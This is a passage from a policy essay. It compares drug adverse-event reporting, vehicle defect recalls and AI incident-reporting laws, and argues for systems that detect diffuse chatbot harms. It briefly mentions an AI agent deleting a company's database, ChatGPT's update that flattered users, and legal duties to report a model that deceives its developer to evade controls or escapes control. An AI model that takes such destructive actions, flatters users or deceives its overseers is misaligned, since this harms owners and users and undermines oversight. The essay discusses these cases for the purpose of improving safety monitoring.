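A ratio of 20 doesn't mean that the drug makes the reaction 20 times as likely. If the drug also caused nausea, and this led to another 9,000 reports, the ratio would fall from 20 to 2, even though the dangerous reaction would be just as common. Other drugs can hide a signal too. If one of them led to 2,000 reports of the same reaction, the reaction's share of reports for all other drugs would rise to about 2.1%, and the ratio would fall to just below 1.

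### Missing reports and missing users

Most side effects never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported to the authorities. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

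Even a dramatic reaction can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels off in sheets, usually because of a drug. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a study in which doctors and others reported only 4% of 674 Canadian cases over six years, or about 27. But it also cites an Australian hospital study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions in which about 72% of cases were reported, so low reporting isn't inevitable.

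Under-reporting does not necessarily distort the proportional reporting ratio, which stays the same if people report 6% of every kind of reaction to every drug. But more people will be harmed before regulators notice a problem. At that rate, a reaction that harms 50 people will produce about three reports, the minimum that Evans and colleagues required, while one that harms 15 will probably produce one or none.

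Uneven reporting is more misleading. The FDA warns that publicity affects whether people report an event, and that a patient and a manufacturer may both report the same one. If a news story made people three times as likely to report one side effect of one drug, the ratio could almost triple even though the drug had not changed.

Reports also lack a count of the people who took the drug without harm. Suppose one drug has 200 reports of liver failure among 10 million users, and another has 50 among 500,000. The second drug has five times as many reports per user. The FDA therefore says its reports cannot show how often a side effect occurs.

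Health records can fill part of this gap, because they show who took a drug and who later fell ill. Analysts can check them every month as new data arrive, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once, running it ten times on growing data raises the chance of at least one to about 19%. The FDA often uses a method that sets a stricter threshold in advance to allow for this.

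Schuemie and colleagues show that health records can mislead for other reasons. They tested whether swine flu vaccinations in 2009 and 2010 were linked to any of 93 conditions that the vaccine almost certainly doesn't cause, such as a bruised toe, so any link they found was probably an error. When they compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, the errors varied widely and tended to make the vaccine look harmful. The errors were much smaller when they compared the same people at different times. In their data, correcting for such errors mattered more than correcting for repeated testing.

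The FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on 11 March 2026, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Morgan Lewis. AEMS replaces FAERS, the previous database for drugs, and several others. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 per report. The agency now publishes reports as they arrive instead of every three months.

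Faster publication could help outside researchers find signals sooner. However, CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* notes that the FDA had not explained how it would check the credibility of reports published in real time. The new system did not change what companies must report, and it does not supply the missing count of users.

### A bowel blockage and ordinary heart attacks

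Reports work best when a harm is unusual and follows soon after exposure. In 1998 American doctors began giving infants RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, a virus that causes severe diarrhoea. In trials, five of the 10,054 infants who got the vaccine and one of the 4,633 who did not had developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. Chance could easily explain that difference.

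By early July 1999, the national vaccine safety database had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that doctors stop using the vaccine while it investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later estimates put the risk at about one in 10,000 vaccinated infants. Fifteen reports were enough to prompt this response because the condition is rare in young infants, parents can't ignore it, and it often appeared within two weeks of a dose.

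The painkiller Vioxx caused much more harm over a longer period. Merck began selling it in 1999, mainly for arthritis. In a trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo found heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems in 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 26 of 1,299 on the placebo.

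Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor had little reason to suspect Vioxx when a patient had one. In the placebo trial, the rates were 1.50 events per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients could expect 0.75 events a year if they all took Vioxx and 0.39 if none did. No doctor could notice that difference in their own practice, and few would report a heart attack as a side effect of a painkiller.

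Researchers could detect the harm from Vioxx by comparing large groups of people. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues studied the records of about 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan, and estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Two years later, its maker, Merck, agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, or about $35,000 to $55,000 per estimated case. Merck paid for some of the harm because there was good evidence of it, but only after millions of people had taken the drug.

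When an AI agent deletes a company's database, the owner notices within hours and knows what happened. But a wrong dose, bad financial advice or worsening depression looks like a misfortune that people also suffer without AI. A system that relies on victims' reports would probably miss most of these harms, even if there were thousands.

### Defects in cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects complaints from American drivers about possible defects. Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after failing Firestone tyres had killed more than 200 people. The law led to an early-warning programme in which manufacturers also regularly send NHTSA information about deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints that may involve a defect.

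Regulators can act on what they find. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, tell owners and normally provide a free remedy. If the manufacturer denies that a defect exists, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court.

Self-driving cars have an additional reporting system. In 2021 NHTSA ordered their makers to report crashes. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, describe a one-day deadline, which NHTSA extended in 2025 to five days for serious crashes. They argue that rapid reports help regulators find software faults and issue timely recalls.

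But data are useful only if somebody connects them. From the early 2000s, General Motors (GM) sold small cars with a weak ignition switch. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of its normal position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the steering and brakes lost power assistance, and the airbags could fail to inflate in a crash.

GM's engineers knew in 2005 that the cars could stall, but they treated this as an inconvenience rather than a safety problem. In 2006 one of them approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. Investigators who later compared older and newer cars couldn't understand why the newer ones behaved differently, since according to the records both had the same switch.

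Regulators missed the defect too. In 2007 a senior NHTSA official proposed an investigation into airbags that had not inflated, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from GM. Colleagues saw no clear trend and decided not to investigate. A Wisconsin police report from the same year, already in NHTSA's files, suggested that the position of the ignition switch had kept the airbags from inflating in a fatal crash.

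GM finally began recalling the cars in February 2014, and the recall grew to about 2.6 million. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, or about one for every 21,000 recalled cars over roughly a decade. Hardly any owner could have discovered the danger from experience. The New York Times counted more than 260 complaints to NHTSA about sudden stalling in these cars over 11 years, an average of about two a month.

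Part of the problem was that people classified the same defect in different ways. A driver might complain about a stalled engine while a crash investigator wrote about an airbag, so each category could look unremarkable. Reports about AI could be split up in the same way, with an invented fact appearing as a medical injury in one report, a financial loss in another and a customer-service complaint in a third.

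### Recalling software

A recall is a formal notice that identifies a defect, the vehicles affected and the planned remedy, and it doesn't always require anyone to return a car. When the defect is in software, the manufacturer can often send a new version to every vehicle. This is especially easy for Waymo, because it operates its own fleet and doesn't have to persuade private owners to install anything.

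Waymo's 2026 recalls also show that a software fix can fail. Its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after the June recall, and the company had announced another recall for the same fault by the end of November.

Regulators could recognise the continuing problem because someone was counting the incidents. If Waymo now released a new version and kept driving the same number of miles in similar conditions, 40 days without an incident would be strong evidence that the remedy worked. At the autumn rate of 11 incidents in 40 days, the chance of having none in that time would be about one in 60,000.

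In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. This resembled a software recall in some ways, since the company replaced the faulty version for everyone within days. But OpenAI decided for itself whether the fault was serious enough to act on and what to publish about it. A formal recall system for chatbots could require a developer to say which versions had a fault, how many conversations it affected and how anyone would know that the replacement was better.

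### Finding the people at greater risk

Reports can show who is most at risk, even when nobody knows what share of victims come forward. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed. If young men received 10% of vaccine doses but accounted for 40% of reports of a side effect, they would appear in those reports four times as often as expected.

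The researchers tested this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They took the reports in the order they arrived and, after each report, tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. The test accounted for the number of groups and the repeated checks. It raised an alarm once a group's share was clearly more than two, two and a half or three times the expected level, depending on the setting.

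The quickest version of the test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 34 reports, on 22 February 2021. The slowest needed 111 reports and identified them on 20 April. The FDA added a warning about myocarditis to its vaccine information in late June, about two months after even the slowest version would have identified the group.

However, the researchers already knew what to look for. They selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, whereas a regulator in early 2021 would first have had to suspect it. They also needed the number of people vaccinated in each group, and had to estimate some of these numbers because the official data listed age and sex separately.

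A group may also be over-represented in the reports because its members are more willing to report. If a group is over-represented by a factor of β, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most *b* times the average, then its risk is at least β/*b* times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

The same calculation could help with AI. Suppose people who take blood thinners make up 1% of a chatbot's users but submit 20% of the reports about dangerous medical advice. Even if they are four times as likely as other users to report a harm, their risk of harm is at least five times the average. A developer could then test the chatbot on questions about blood thinners. But to do the calculation, the developer would need to know how many users take blood thinners, and few users would expect a chatbot company to record that.

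### Collecting reports about AI

In a separate proposal, Dai and colleagues describe a reporting system for AI that they call aggregated individual reporting. People who use an AI system, or whom it affects, would report specific experiences with it. Someone would combine these reports over time to look for patterns, having decided in advance which patterns should lead to action. Dai and colleagues know of no such public system in widespread use for AI.

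Existing incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different AI systems. They are useful records of what can go wrong, but they can't show that a particular model has become more dangerous since last month. Because they depend on journalists, they also tend to miss the same undramatic failures that don't cause public outcry.

Who runs a reporting system affects what it can do. A developer knows when it changed its model and can fix a fault directly, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. A hospital that uses an AI tool to write up appointments can collect doctors' corrections and press the supplier for improvements. A government agency or charity is more independent but knows less about the model, and a charity may run out of money.

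Combining reports matters as much as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank or lender, which must respond. This helps individual customers. Academics have also found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from such patterns. The vaccine database exists mainly so that officials can look for patterns.

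Public reports about AI may be less useful than doctors' reports about drugs. Many people would complain about answers they merely disliked, and organised groups could flood the system to damage a company. Dai and colleagues accept that the reports might be too noisy or biased to use, but they think only a real system can settle the question. This is reasonable, since a trial would cost little compared with the harm it might reveal.

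Gailmard and colleagues examined 11 American reporting systems and identified five design choices that matter most: which events people must report, how often officials revise the rules, how the law penalises or protects those who report, whether reporting is compulsory, and who can see the data. They recommend compulsory reports from developers about a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports from everyone else. They argue that broad rules could make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones.

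They also want to protect companies that report honestly. In aviation, pilots who report their mistakes to a NASA-run system can avoid some penalties for them, and Gailmard and colleagues credit this approach with improving the industry's safety culture. But if reporting shielded an AI developer from every consequence, the developer would learn about its failures without having to pay for them. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting companies from fines for what they report while still allowing victims to sue.

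### How chatbots differ from drugs

A drug usually stays the same for decades, so investigators can combine reports from different years. A chatbot may change every few weeks, and its developer may replace a faulty version before enough reports arrive to identify the fault. The next version may still have the fault. Each report would therefore need to include the version and the time of the conversation.

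A developer is more likely to notice that an update has made failures more common if people report more of them. The hypothetical chatbot has about 90,000 failures in a 30-day month. The table shows what would happen if an update doubled that number. It assumes the developer investigates when a month's count of reports is so high that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time.

| Share of failures that people report | Reports in a normal month | Reports after the update | Chance that the developer notices within a month |
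|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 100 | 5,400 | 10,800 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 180 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 18 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 11% |

One-in-a-million failures are therefore common enough to detect even if very few people report them. But the table treats all failures as one kind. If there were 100 equally common kinds and an update doubled the rate of just one, a developer that received reports of one failure in 1,000 would see reports of that kind rise from 0.9 to 1.8 a month. It would have only an 11% chance of noticing the increase within a month.

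Gailmard and colleagues warn that reports can't show how large a risk is without data on how often people use a system and for what. Developers know how many messages they receive, and Anthropic has shown that a model can sort conversations by subject. Developers could therefore publish, for instance, how many questions about medicines each version of a model answered in a month. That would give outsiders a better count of exposure than drug regulators often have, although it would not cover models that people download and run themselves.

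People may not want to send a regulator a conversation about their health or their marriage, and the relatives of someone who has died may not be able to get into their account. But a saved conversation is much better evidence than a doctor's memory of what a patient took. With the user's permission, engineers could put the same question to the model thousands of times and measure how often it fails.

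The hardest problem is that people can't report harm they don't recognise. More reporting forms would not have revealed the danger of Vioxx much sooner, because the heart attacks it caused looked like any others to doctors. For AI, the studies of consenting users described earlier would be the equivalent of health records, and reports could suggest what those studies should look for.

### What developers must report by law

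Laws on AI incidents already exist in California, New York and the European Union, but their thresholds differ greatly.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm, and some cases of lost control, stolen models or deception | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of such models | Largely the same incidents | 72 hours |
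| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply them | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and some other serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Their developers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

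A developer must also report even one death or injury if it results from loss of control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights. It must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The developer has 24 hours to report an incident that creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow California's definitions closely.

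Neither law would cover the hypothetical chatbot's harms. They total $1.095 billion a year, above California's limit, but come from more than a million separate incidents. Even if the chatbot's wrong doses killed one person every week, or 52 a year, the developer would not have to report any of the deaths under SB 53, because no single incident would involve more than 50 people or a loss of control as the law describes it.

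California's law also lets the public report incidents, but only of the same kinds. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of the reports without identifying details. The reports may help officials learn about early signs of a catastrophe, which is the law's purpose, but they will not show how many ordinary users a chatbot has harmed.

The European threshold is much lower, because one death or serious harm to one person's health can count as a serious incident, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. The wrong doses could qualify. But the rules for high-risk systems cover particular uses, such as recruitment and some medical devices, and a general chatbot will often fall outside them. An amendment has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

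The separate duty for the most powerful general models already applies and is more promising for chatbots. Its main weakness is that developers can report only the harms they know about. If a user dies after taking a wrong dose and the family blames the illness, the developer may never learn of the death. Small financial losses like those the hypothetical chatbot causes would not count under any of these laws, however many people suffered them.

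Drug law is more demanding. American drug companies must report a serious side effect not listed on the drug's label within 15 days, even if it harmed only one patient and nobody has proved that the drug caused it. California also set a 15-day deadline, but it covers far fewer kinds of events. A similar rule for chatbots might require developers to report every credible claim of death or serious injury and to publish a yearly count of less serious complaints.

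Such a rule need not overwhelm officials. If people reported one in 1,000 of the hypothetical chatbot's failures, there would be about 1,100 reports a year, compared with the 6 million the FDA handles. The larger burden would come from complaints about answers that were merely annoying or turned out to be correct, which is why Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with severe cases. But "severe" should refer to the harm to one person, as it does for drugs, because a threshold of 50 victims in one incident excludes harm spread across separate incidents.

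### How to tell whether a reporting system works

To judge whether a reporting system works, researchers would first need to estimate the share of failures that users report. The number of reports alone would not show this, because publicity or trivial complaints could increase it. Researchers could recruit a random sample of users who agree to let reviewers check all their conversations. If the reviewers found 200 harmful answers and the users had reported two of them, the reporting rate would be about 1%.

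Researchers could also test signal detection methods on past faults. In August 2025, Anthropic took weeks to connect users' complaints with faults in the systems that ran Claude. Researchers could sort those complaints by date and model, run a method on them, and see whether it would have raised an alarm earlier. They should also run it on months without a known fault, since a method that raises an alarm every month would be useless.

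Complaints unrelated to a model's answers could help identify the effects of publicity, much as bruised toes revealed errors in the vaccine data. If complaints about passwords and bills rise by 40% in the same week as complaints about medical advice, people may have become more willing to complain. The model is a more likely cause if only the complaints about medical advice rise.

The most important evidence would be what happens after an alarm. The operator should publish how long each investigation took, what the developer changed and how often the failure occurred before and after. Reviewers should then check a new random sample of conversations. If the number of reports falls but the sample contains as many harmful answers as before, the developer hasn't fixed the fault, and people have probably stopped reporting it.
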